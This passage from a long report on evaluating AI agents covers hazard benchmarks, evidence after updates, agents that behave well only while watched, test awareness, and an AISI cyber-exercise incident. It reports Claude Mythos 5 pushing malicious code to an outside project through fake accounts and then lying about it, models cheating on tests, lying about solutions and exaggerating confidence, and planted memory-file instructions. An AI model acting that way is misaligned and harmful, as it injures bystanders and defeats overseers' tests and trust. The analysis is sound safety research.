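- an error that does not reveal whether the agent's last change went through

Across 16 models, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% with no hazards to 31.3% with all of them, and the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra rising from fifth to first and Gemini 3.8 Flash falling from a tie for third to eighth. A company that chose between these models on their results without hazards could easily have picked one that performs worse than the alternatives when hazards are present.

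Higher stakes did not make the models more careful. They obeyed unauthorised messages about as often when the request moved money or credentials as when the user could easily undo the change. These effect sizes will not carry over directly to a real business, because few ordinary sessions contain all four hazards and small details changed the results. For example, the models lost 3.6% of their passes when hidden instructions arrived by email and 24.3% when they arrived by text message.

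### Updates to the agent

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent four scientific tasks that involved specialist models, such as estimating galaxies' redshifts from images. They varied the information in its instructions, its time limit, the size of its language model and two other settings. The information had the largest effect. Asking the agent to check its work did little to change its behaviour, but giving it a dedicated checking tool changed it substantially. Rewriting an agent's instructions may therefore change the agent more than replacing its model would.

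One good run after an update proves little. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished on some runs but not on others, and Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison takes about five runs of each configuration.

An agent can change without a new release. Many agents read memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next, and skill files, which contain instructions for a particular kind of job. Both people and the agents themselves can edit these files. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) cites a demonstration in which Cisco researchers planted instructions in Claude Code's memory file, which changed how Claude Code behaved in later sessions and other projects.

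Leshin and colleagues tried to detect such shifts from the edits alone. A text-embedding model turns the old and new versions of a skill file into lists of numbers, and a fitted formula scores the difference between them for one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data. The score correctly identified whether the tendency had increased or decreased in 91.2% of 68 edits, compared with 63.2% for simple keyword rules and 100% for GPT-5.4. But the fitted score is fast and always gives the same answer for the same edit.

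However, the researchers created the edits to push clearly in one direction, and the score measures a file, not what the agent does after reading it. The shop could use the score to decide when to stop adding to an old record, but it would still need new runs to find out how the changed agent behaves.

After a change, organisations tend either to keep the whole record or to throw it away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a middle course, again using conservative Bayesian inference. Their example is a self-driving car that has a clean winter record and now has to drive in summer, in the same city with the same software. The assessor wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of summer driving scenarios end in failure, and starts with two beliefs:

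- 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure probability is no higher than 0.01%
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving

After 200 clean summer scenarios alone, the assessor can justify 84.4% confidence in the claim. An earlier record of 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises that to 89.9%, about the same increase as 120 more clean summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much the old record can contribute.

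Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar reasoning to vehicles whose software has changed. For an AI agent, it is hard to justify the belief that the new version is no worse. Weather and traffic data can support a similar belief about a change of season. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a new model is no worse, since Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Replaying old sessions with the new version would give better evidence, but only about the situations in those sessions.

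### A different claim from the same record

A record can also fail to support a claim because of how the agent's attempts build on one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and count how often it gets through. If it never does, the result is called a clean sheet.

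Their main example uses results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If the agent has the same probability *p* of passing each one, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. At 97.5% confidence, the upper bound on *p* is 8.8%. How many attempts such an agent would need to become dangerous depends on the consequences of a failure for the agent.

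If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four milestones in a row to finish, with a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. If it makes *B* attempts, each at one milestone, this streak can start on any of the first *B* − 3. So the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185.

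If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, even with failures in between. With an 8.8% chance at each milestone, its chance of completing the task is about 0.8% after ten attempts, above 1% after eleven, and nearly 100% after 169. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1% bound over 169 attempts if the agent always starts again, but over only ten if it can save its work.

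Adding a memory file or a shared folder can therefore make an old safety result useless, even if the agent gets no better at any single step. In July, OpenAI's agents had this kind of help from material that earlier agents had left. It can also be impractical to collect enough evidence about agents that keep their progress. To show that the risk is below 0.01% over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 failures if each failure resets the task, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

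Even the bound of 169 depends on assumptions that the test does not check. The agent must have no route around the milestones, and it must be no more likely to pass one in real use than from the testers' prepared starting point. The second condition, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, fails if the agent learns from its attempts or if one hidden cause affects several of them. For example, if one leaked password would get the agent past all four milestones, its chance of passing them all is the chance of finding that password, and multiplying four small probabilities gives far too low a figure.

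### What to write in the record

The shop can only judge whether its old sessions still count if it wrote down enough about them. An entry for its 500 sessions might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact dated release of the model |
| Configuration | Instructions, tools, permissions, memory and skill files, each with its own version number |
| Conditions | 440 bug fixes, 50 software upgrades and 10 migrations, across 35 parts of the code, with no access to payments |
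| Supervision | A developer approved every command and refused 12, of which 5 would have caused harm |
| Period | March to May 2026, with the date of every change to the items above |

Because of the supervision entry, the shop can claim a clean record only for the agent and developer together. The agent alone failed at least five times in 500 sessions, so its failure probability could be as high as about 2%.

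Model providers often offer a general name that can point to different releases over time, so recording that name may not identify the exact version tested. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that they used two such names without specifying a dated release, so anyone who repeats their test may be testing a different model.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) suggests attaching to each piece of evidence a list of everything that went into it, with version numbers. Software can then flag the evidence as out of date when any item on the list has a newer version. This would work well for agents because their instructions and skill files are already text that developers can keep under version control. The list should include even small changes. For its two most demanding safety levels, the railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends detailed documentation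 of minor changes, as well as a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience (quoted in Schäbe and Braband, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, 2015).

The record also has to specify what counts as one run. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not include the number that were harmful. Readers therefore could not estimate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users than the share of prompts that produced them.

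Finally, the shop should log enough detail to classify any future failure. Salako and Muhammad considered a car's safety monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Distinguishing the two in the log made no difference while the record was clean. After one failure, an assessor who knew its type could need about 1,000 times as many further clean runs to regain 95% confidence as one who didn't. With weaker prior evidence, no number of clean runs was enough. The less detailed log therefore produced the more optimistic conclusion, even though the method was meant to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, operating conditions and inputs for every decision where practical, including those that went well.

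## Can observation identify an agent that behaves well only while watched?

A clean run counts in an agent's favour only if a worse agent might have failed it. A careless agent would probably fail some runs. But an agent that misbehaves only when unwatched would pass every watched run, so a longer clean record is no evidence that an agent isn't of this kind.

### Three agents and one record

Suppose the online shop is considering a new agent. The shop assigns a 90% probability that the agent is sound, meaning that it never fails. It assigns 5% that the agent is careless and fails in 1% of runs, and 5% that it is conditional, meaning that it behaves perfectly when observed and misbehaves otherwise. The shop then observes 1,000 runs, all clean. To apply Bayes' rule, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance that this kind of agent would produce that record, then rescales the results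 to add up to 100%.

| Kind of agent | Probability before | Chance of 1,000 clean observed runs | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Careless | 5% | 0.004% | 0.0002% |
| Conditional | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |

Given this record, the agent is almost certainly not careless. It is slightly more likely than before to be conditional, because the probability lost by the careless type is shared among the remaining types. Before the test, the shop thought a sound agent 18 times as likely as a conditional one, and the ratio would still be 18 after a million clean runs, because both agents would produce the same observations with the same probabilities. This is called behavioural indistinguishability.

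The result changes if the conditional agent sometimes misjudges whether anyone is watching. Suppose it reveals itself this way once in 1,000 runs on average. It then has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 runs cleanly, so 1,000 clean runs lower the probability that the agent is conditional to about 2.0%, and 3,000 lower it to 0.3%. These figures assume that the shop notices every slip. At its detection rate of 25.2%, 1,000 runs without a reported failure would lower the probability only to about 4.1%.

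### A theorem about finite tests

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of the case in which the agent never slips. An evaluation covers a finite set of histories, each a sequence of inputs and the agent's responses. The agent takes its next action *a* with probability π(*a* | *h*, *z*), where *h* is the history and *z* is anything else the agent can detect, such as the wording of its instructions. The agent is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a *z* that carries any information about whether an evaluation is under way. This definition does not require intent, so it includes an agent that breaks down when it meets an unfamiliar format.

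The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only behaviour, and only in the finite set of histories.
- Agents can make their actions depend on *z*.
- Two different agents exist that act identically throughout the evaluation and differently somewhere outside it.

It concludes that no test based on this evaluation can tell which of the two agents it is examining.

In the proof, the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of each input, which the evaluator controls, and each response, which the agent controls, averaged over the signals the evaluation gives off. The two agents respond with the same probabilities to every history and signal that occurs in the evaluation, so each transcript is equally likely for both. Any rule for reading the results must therefore pass both agents equally often. Repeating the evaluation does not help, because each repetition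 has the same probabilities for both agents.

The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem matters in practice only if such pairs exist among agents that people might use, and Santos-Grueiro gives two illustrations. In one, a simulated grid with patches of lava, guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the layouts the agent meets later. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky short cut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%, so the worse agent scored slightly better. In later use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

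The other illustration uses a small language model, which Santos-Grueiro trained to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced ordinary use. On new prompts, it gave the trained label every time. When the instructions were reworded, it gave the trained label in only 15.9% of cases and usually gave neither label, so the switch depended heavily on exact wording. A tester who reworded the evaluation prompts would have noticed strange answers but would not have learned what the model did in ordinary use, because it never gave the ordinary-use label in 1,440 such prompts.

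A passed test therefore shows that an agent is one of those that would pass, some of which may behave differently in other conditions. This does not mean that the agent is deceptive or that testing is useless, and Santos-Grueiro rejects both conclusions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) surveys several mathematical limits on verifying AI systems but notes that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, a refund cap is easy to verify, whatever kind of agent asks for the refund.

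### How probable a conditional agent is

A clean record cannot change the probability of a perfectly conditional agent relative to that of a sound one, so this ratio depends on what the shop believed beforehand. If the shop had initially given the conditional agent a probability of one in 10,000, that probability would have stayed about the same, and the shop could have ignored that possibility for most purposes.

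There are good reasons to start with a low probability that an agent behaves well only while watched. Programmers assume that their refund function won't start paying double in 2031, even though no amount of past testing can rule it out, because somebody would have had to write the extra rule. An agent that behaves differently when unwatched likewise needs two ways of behaving and a rule for switching between them, while a consistent agent needs only one way of behaving.

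Santos-Grueiro answers that the small model learned its switch through ordinary training on about 1,500 examples, so a preference for simplicity does not reliably prevent such behaviour. This is true when the examples are designed to teach the switch, as these were, but we can infer little from it about how often training produces a switch that nobody intended.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) includes cases that help show when a low figure is justified. Volkswagen deliberately equipped its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily cut emissions. HP deliberately built printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing, then began to reject it several months later.

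Conditional behaviour can also arise without anyone designing it. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to keep replication rates low, so they checked the rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others. Fast replication was an advantage that the researchers penalised only during the checks, so selection favoured a switch without any planning by the organisms. The shop should therefore give a higher starting probability to a conditional agent if training rewarded something that only the tests penalised. How often current models behave differently under test has to be measured by experiment, because it cannot be derived from the theorem.

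### How well an agent has to recognise tests

The theorem's two agents behave identically during the evaluation, which a real agent might find hard to do. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, 10,000 real tasks. Suppose the assistant is misaligned and acts as if it gains only from inserting security flaws into real work. If it always knows when it is being tested, it can pass every test and then sabotage all 10,000 tasks.

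If it cannot distinguish tests from real tasks at all, it has to use one probability of sabotage, *p*, for both. Its expected number of successful sabotages is the chance of passing the tests times the number of flaws it inserts afterwards:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

This is greatest when *p* is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws instead of 10,000. Provided the testers recognise every flaw, realistic tests would therefore catch it 63% of the time and otherwise limit the damage.

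Most agents would fall between these extremes. For them, Santos-Grueiro proves that if tests and real runs are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information, in nats, that *z* carries about which is which. (Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats.) A single cue that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.005 nats, so the limit is 10 percentage points. Making tests more realistic lowers *I* and therefore the limit.

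However, an agent can be bad at recognising tests in general and still recognise some real runs with certainty. Suppose 10% of the shop's real runs contain something that no test contains, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment, while the other 90% look exactly like tests. In an even mix of tests and real runs, an agent that guessed which was which would be right only 55% of the time. But if it misbehaved only after seeing the confirmation, it could pass every test and still misbehave in 10% of real runs.

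Kovařík and colleagues show that waiting like this can be a strategic agent's best policy, and that more tests then do not raise the chance of catching it. But if tests often contain signs that they are tests, and real runs rarely contain signs that they are real, the agent treats a run without any signs as its best opportunity. A few realistic tests can then catch it. The shop therefore needs to check both whether its tests look realistic and whether live use contains anything the tests could never include.

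### Reviewing the sessions nobody seemed to watch

An agent may act as if unobserved when the shop will only review the session later. If the shop logs every session and reviews a random sample a month afterwards, it can catch a conditional agent misbehaving in sessions the agent treated as private. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of those sessions, a random sample of 300 of them has a 95% chance of including at least one case. This is consistent with the theorem, because the shop has added these sessions to its evaluation, and the two agents no longer behave alike within it.

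Later review has the same gaps as any other monitoring, and it fails if the agent can predict which sessions people will read. Any harm happens before the review, so the shop must also be able to tolerate it. A month's delay is acceptable for a few wrong refunds but not for a leaked customer database.

An agent may also behave as if people will read every log. The shop then gets good behaviour for as long as it keeps logging, but the logs provide no evidence about what the agent would do if the logging stopped.

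### New surroundings with nothing hidden

Predictions can fail even when an agent pursues a known goal and conceals nothing. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts as if it had a world model (a set of beliefs about what causes what) and chooses whatever that model predicts will bring the best result. They also assume that observers can measure the result the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it. Even under these generous assumptions, observers cannot fully predict the agent's choices in a new environment.

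In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Observers know how patients do on each. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. Patients who have it and do well on A make up 20% of all patients, and those who have it and do well on B make up 40%. A hospital wants to use the system for people who take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to that level.

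For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing and the results are known. Nobody has observed the other 60% under these conditions, so anything from none to all of them might do well. This gives a range for each treatment:

| Treatment | Lowest possible share doing well | Highest possible share | Share in one possible world model | Share in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
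| A | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

Both world models fit all the earlier observations exactly. Before the second drug, B worked for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so an agent with either model would have preferred B. Now an agent with the first model would still choose B, but an agent with the second would switch to A. Observers who had seen the agent prefer B could not rule out that switch.

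Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision. In this example, observers can rule out A only if B's worst case is better than A's best case. For that, B's observed lead among patients with the relevant blood pressure, measured as a share of all patients, must exceed the share of patients never observed at that level. The lead is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points and the unobserved share is 60%, so observers cannot rule out A. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had naturally had that blood pressure, and that 70% of all patients had it and did well on B, compared with 30% on A. Observers could then have ruled out A, because the lead of 40 points would have exceeded the unobserved 10%.

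If a condition has never occurred, the unobserved share is 100% and this method cannot rule anything out. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no record can rule out any decision if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed and nobody can specify how.

The analysis also covers an agent that pursues a hidden substitute for the intended goal. Suppose the medical AI has its own measure of health, which is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the patient actually does well. The ranges widen, but the record still provides some information. In the worst case for B, the agent could rate it 64 percentage points below A, compared with 40 when the goal was known. If observers know nothing about how the hidden goal relates to the visible one, the record provides no information about what the agent will choose. This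 is why the conditional agent is dangerous, as observers can't infer from its visible results what it does elsewhere.

These ranges are deliberately conservative, because they allow every world model that fits the data, however strange. Bellot and colleagues show that the ranges narrow when more is known about cause and effect. Real agents may therefore be more predictable than the ranges suggest, but the shop would need evidence about how the agent works, or about its environment, to justify using narrower ones.

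### Good behaviour as an investment

An agent may also behave well because it has something to lose. The economics paper *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models this possibility with a chain store that faces possible competitors one after another. A "weak" store loses money by fighting a price war, while a "strong" one profits from it, and the competitors do not know which kind they face. The weak store fights early competitors anyway to keep later ones away. With the payoffs in the paper's example, even if competitors think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the store is strong, they will stay out while more than ten of them remain.

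During this phase, the competitors would learn nothing from a fight, because both kinds of store would fight. The probability that the store is strong would stay at one in a thousand. Fights become informative only near the end, when a weak store would sometimes give in. If the competitors start with a 10% probability that the store is strong, one late fight raises it to 25% and another to 50%. Even then, a weak store gives in to the last competitor, because it has no later competitors to deter.

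Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, find the same pattern in a different model. They also explain that the store's record is informative because competitors are unsure what kind of store it is. If competitors knew exactly what the store gained from each action, they could calculate its next move and its past would be irrelevant.

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an AI agent. Suppose the agent acts as if it gains *v* from each run in which people trust it, and values each later run at δ times the one before, where δ is less than 1. Continued trust is then worth

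*V* = δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v* / (1 − δ)

Misbehaving in the current run would bring an extra gain *g*. With probability *d*, someone detects it and the trust ends, so the expected loss is *dV*. The agent behaves well as long as

*g* < *dV*

If *v* is 1 and δ is 0.99, then *V* is 99. At the shop's detection rate of 25.2%, the agent behaves well whenever misbehaving would gain it less than about 25. If no opportunity in its 500 clean sessions was worth more than 10, a sound agent would have produced the same record. If access to the payment system then offers a gain of 1,000, this agent will misbehave and a sound one will not, and the shop may find out only after the money has gone. Kreps and Wilson's result for a store that discounts its future has the same form. If the loss of reputation is certain (*d* = 1), a fight costs 1 and the store gains *a* from each competitor who stays away,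 the weak store will fight to protect its reputation only if δ is above 1/(*a* + 1).

The condition also implies that a record can expose an agent that gives no weight to the future, because such an agent takes the first gain it meets and ordinary monitoring will soon catch it. A patient agent can resist a long series of small temptations, but only while it expects to keep running. If it learns that the shop will replace it after 20 more runs, it has at most 20 to lose, and at the same detection rate any gain above about 5 is enough to make it misbehave.

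It is unclear how well this model fits AI agents. Many keep nothing between sessions, and an agent whose goals ended with the session would have no reputation to protect. But Kovařík and colleagues point out that the concern requires only that an AI behaves as if it were strategic, and that training or selection could produce such behaviour.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested a language model in a game of this kind. For each task, the agent reports its confidence, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. The researchers prove that consistently honest reports cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame failures on bad luck, and the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. The language model claimed high confidence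 on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. But it exaggerated less than the theory predicted when constant exaggeration would have earned it the most, so the theory is a rough guide to how much an agent will mislead people.

The game also shows that an agent can protect its record by reporting low confidence when it expects to fail, so that the user does the task herself and never sees the failure. The shop should therefore log the tasks its agent declined, because the clean sessions exclude them.

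The same model can behave differently when the payoffs change. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announced commitments in one game but broke them in 61.9% of trials in another. These games are very different from refund work, but the result is a reason not to treat honesty in one setting as a fixed trait.

The shop can make its record of the agent's behaviour more relevant by limiting what the agent could gain from misbehaving. If the payment system caps each refund at $100 and limits the daily total, the agent faces temptations similar to those it has already faced. Raising the cap to $10,000 would make the possible gain from one refund 100 times larger, while the value of continued trust might hardly change. Raising the cap in stages would limit the loss if the agent's behaviour changed, but a clean record at $1,000 would still not show what the agent would do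 at $10,000.

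## Do AI agents behave differently when they suspect a test?

The theorem on indistinguishable agents shows that a model could pass every test and still misbehave elsewhere, but only experiments can show whether current models do this. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. People often use the term for three separate facts: a model can tell tests from real use, it says that it suspects a test, and the suspicion changes what it does. Evaluation awareness makes test results misleading only if the third is true, but most published figures measure the first two.

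### Ability, statements and effects

To measure how well a model can tell tests from real sessions, researchers ask it what a session was for, and they have to include both kinds. A model that answers "test" for 90% of tests and 80% of real sessions would be right only 55% of the time in an even mix, so the 90% figure alone would greatly overstate its ability. The question can also introduce the idea of a test when the model had not considered it while working.

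Measuring what a model says is easier, because researchers can count remarks about testing in its chain of thought. But the count misses any suspicion the model doesn't state, and it can change for unrelated reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

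Anthropic also looks for unstated suspicion in its models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In the latest system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a reader who learns that awareness influenced a choice still doesn't know whether the model would have behaved worse without it.

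To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change only whether the agent suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting chance to cheat. The task was run with and without an extra line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

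This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well, whatever the model suspected. If it did work through suspicion, the 34% is probably too low as an estimate of what Fable 5.2 does when it suspects nothing, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. With *s* for the share of runs in which it suspects a test,

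measured rate = *s* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *s*) × rate when not

If *s* was 40% and suspicion always lowered the rate to 7%, the rate in the remaining runs would be (34 − 0.4 × 7) / 0.6, or 52%.

Fable 5.2 also did well on a wider benchmark that peralice's group is building, cheating in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Those cases looked like grading errors at first, but closer inspection showed that the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. It also exploited accidental flaws in the grading of an ordinary coding task. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, which suggests that its low cheating rate partly reflects the kind of temptation in the benchmark.

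### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Across all seven models, AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

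XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious case. After trying permitted methods without success, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer warned that the change was malicious, the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the agent stopped only when it had used up its allowance of text.

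Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI discovered the problem through general monitoring of network traffic and found no evidence of harm to anyone. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the runs took place over several days.

Some of the exercises were also faulty because their instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of its 10 runs with such instructions. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation, impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another solution, so the 21% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary work.

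### What the agent appeared to believe

Mythos 5 was in a cybersecurity exercise and had good reason to think so, but it mistakenly treated outsiders as part of the exercise. During the run, it called the people it was targeting "personas". In August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

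AISI investigated this by replaying the session with altered information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In a long session, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and rewrote the parts that described real people as being simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the agent was on the real internet. For each version, they asked the model about the maintainer, and separately let it continue its task for up to 50 turns with a simulator in place of the internet.

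With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared the next step. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

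The agent's mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated looks more like a justification for the attack than its main cause. If the agent had attacked only because of that belief, correcting it should have stopped the attack, but an explicit prohibition had far more effect than 16 pieces of evidence about the victim. However, a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect the information that guides it during a long task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to such tasks.

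The agent's arguments support the same reading. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons that did not support that answer. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. In a few, it counted agreement between independent sources as evidence of a simulation. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

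Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier incident, finding that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards saying its targets were simulated. XenoSpectrum adds that, in the later case, early recognition of harm made attacks less likely, but an attack almost never stopped once it had begun. Neither investigation could identify one belief that the agent held throughout. Both relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not be faithful. The targets in AISI's replay were simulated, so a model that said so was correct.

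### Why newer models behaved better

To see whether the behaviour was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and gave them to eight models. Each agent had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
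|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

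GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles. It might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because three quarters of its runs reached the text limit and ended early.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it cannot confidently credit training, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, meaning whether they would respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. In the replays of the original incident, suspecting an alignment test generally led a model not to attack.

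Test awareness would have to be very widespread to explain the whole drop in the attack rate, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Suppose Mythos 5.1 was no better than Mythos 5 except that it never attacked when it suspected a test. It would then have had to suspect a test in almost every run in which it would otherwise have attacked. That is at least about 60% of all runs, and more than 99% if suspicion was no more common in those runs than in the others. In Anthropic's own audit, internal evidence connected awareness to a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. However, that audit used different scenarios, and an opening for an attack may itself look like a test.

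peralice's experiment also counts somewhat against awareness as the whole explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and telling Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark hardly reduced its cheating. But a model might disregard a test when tempted to take a short cut in its code and still become cautious when tempted to attack a stranger. For the newest models, the experiment points the other way, since Fable 5.2 responded strongly to the same line.

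Several further observations would help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | If training explains the improvement | If awareness explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The newer model's attack rate in runs with no stated or internal sign of suspicion | Low | Close to the older model's rate |
| Its rate after researchers remove the signs of a test | Stays low | Rises |
| Its rate after researchers suppress its internal representation of being tested | Stays low | Rises |
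| Incidents in real use, given similar tasks and permissions | Fewer than with the older model | About as many |

None of these is decisive alone. Runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test may contain fewer temptations. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity may disrupt other behaviour, so researchers would need to compare it with a similar but irrelevant change. Real incidents are the most direct evidence but may take a long time to accumulate. Both explanations can also be partly right, in which case researchers should report how much of the improvement remains after each change.

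A low rate in one simulation may not carry over even to another simulation. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1 and roughly 80% with Mythos 5. AISI counted different acts in different scenarios, so the gap between that 30% and AISI's 0.3% doesn't measure awareness of being tested, but it does show that an organisation would be unwise to rely on the lower figure.

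### Tests for research sabotage

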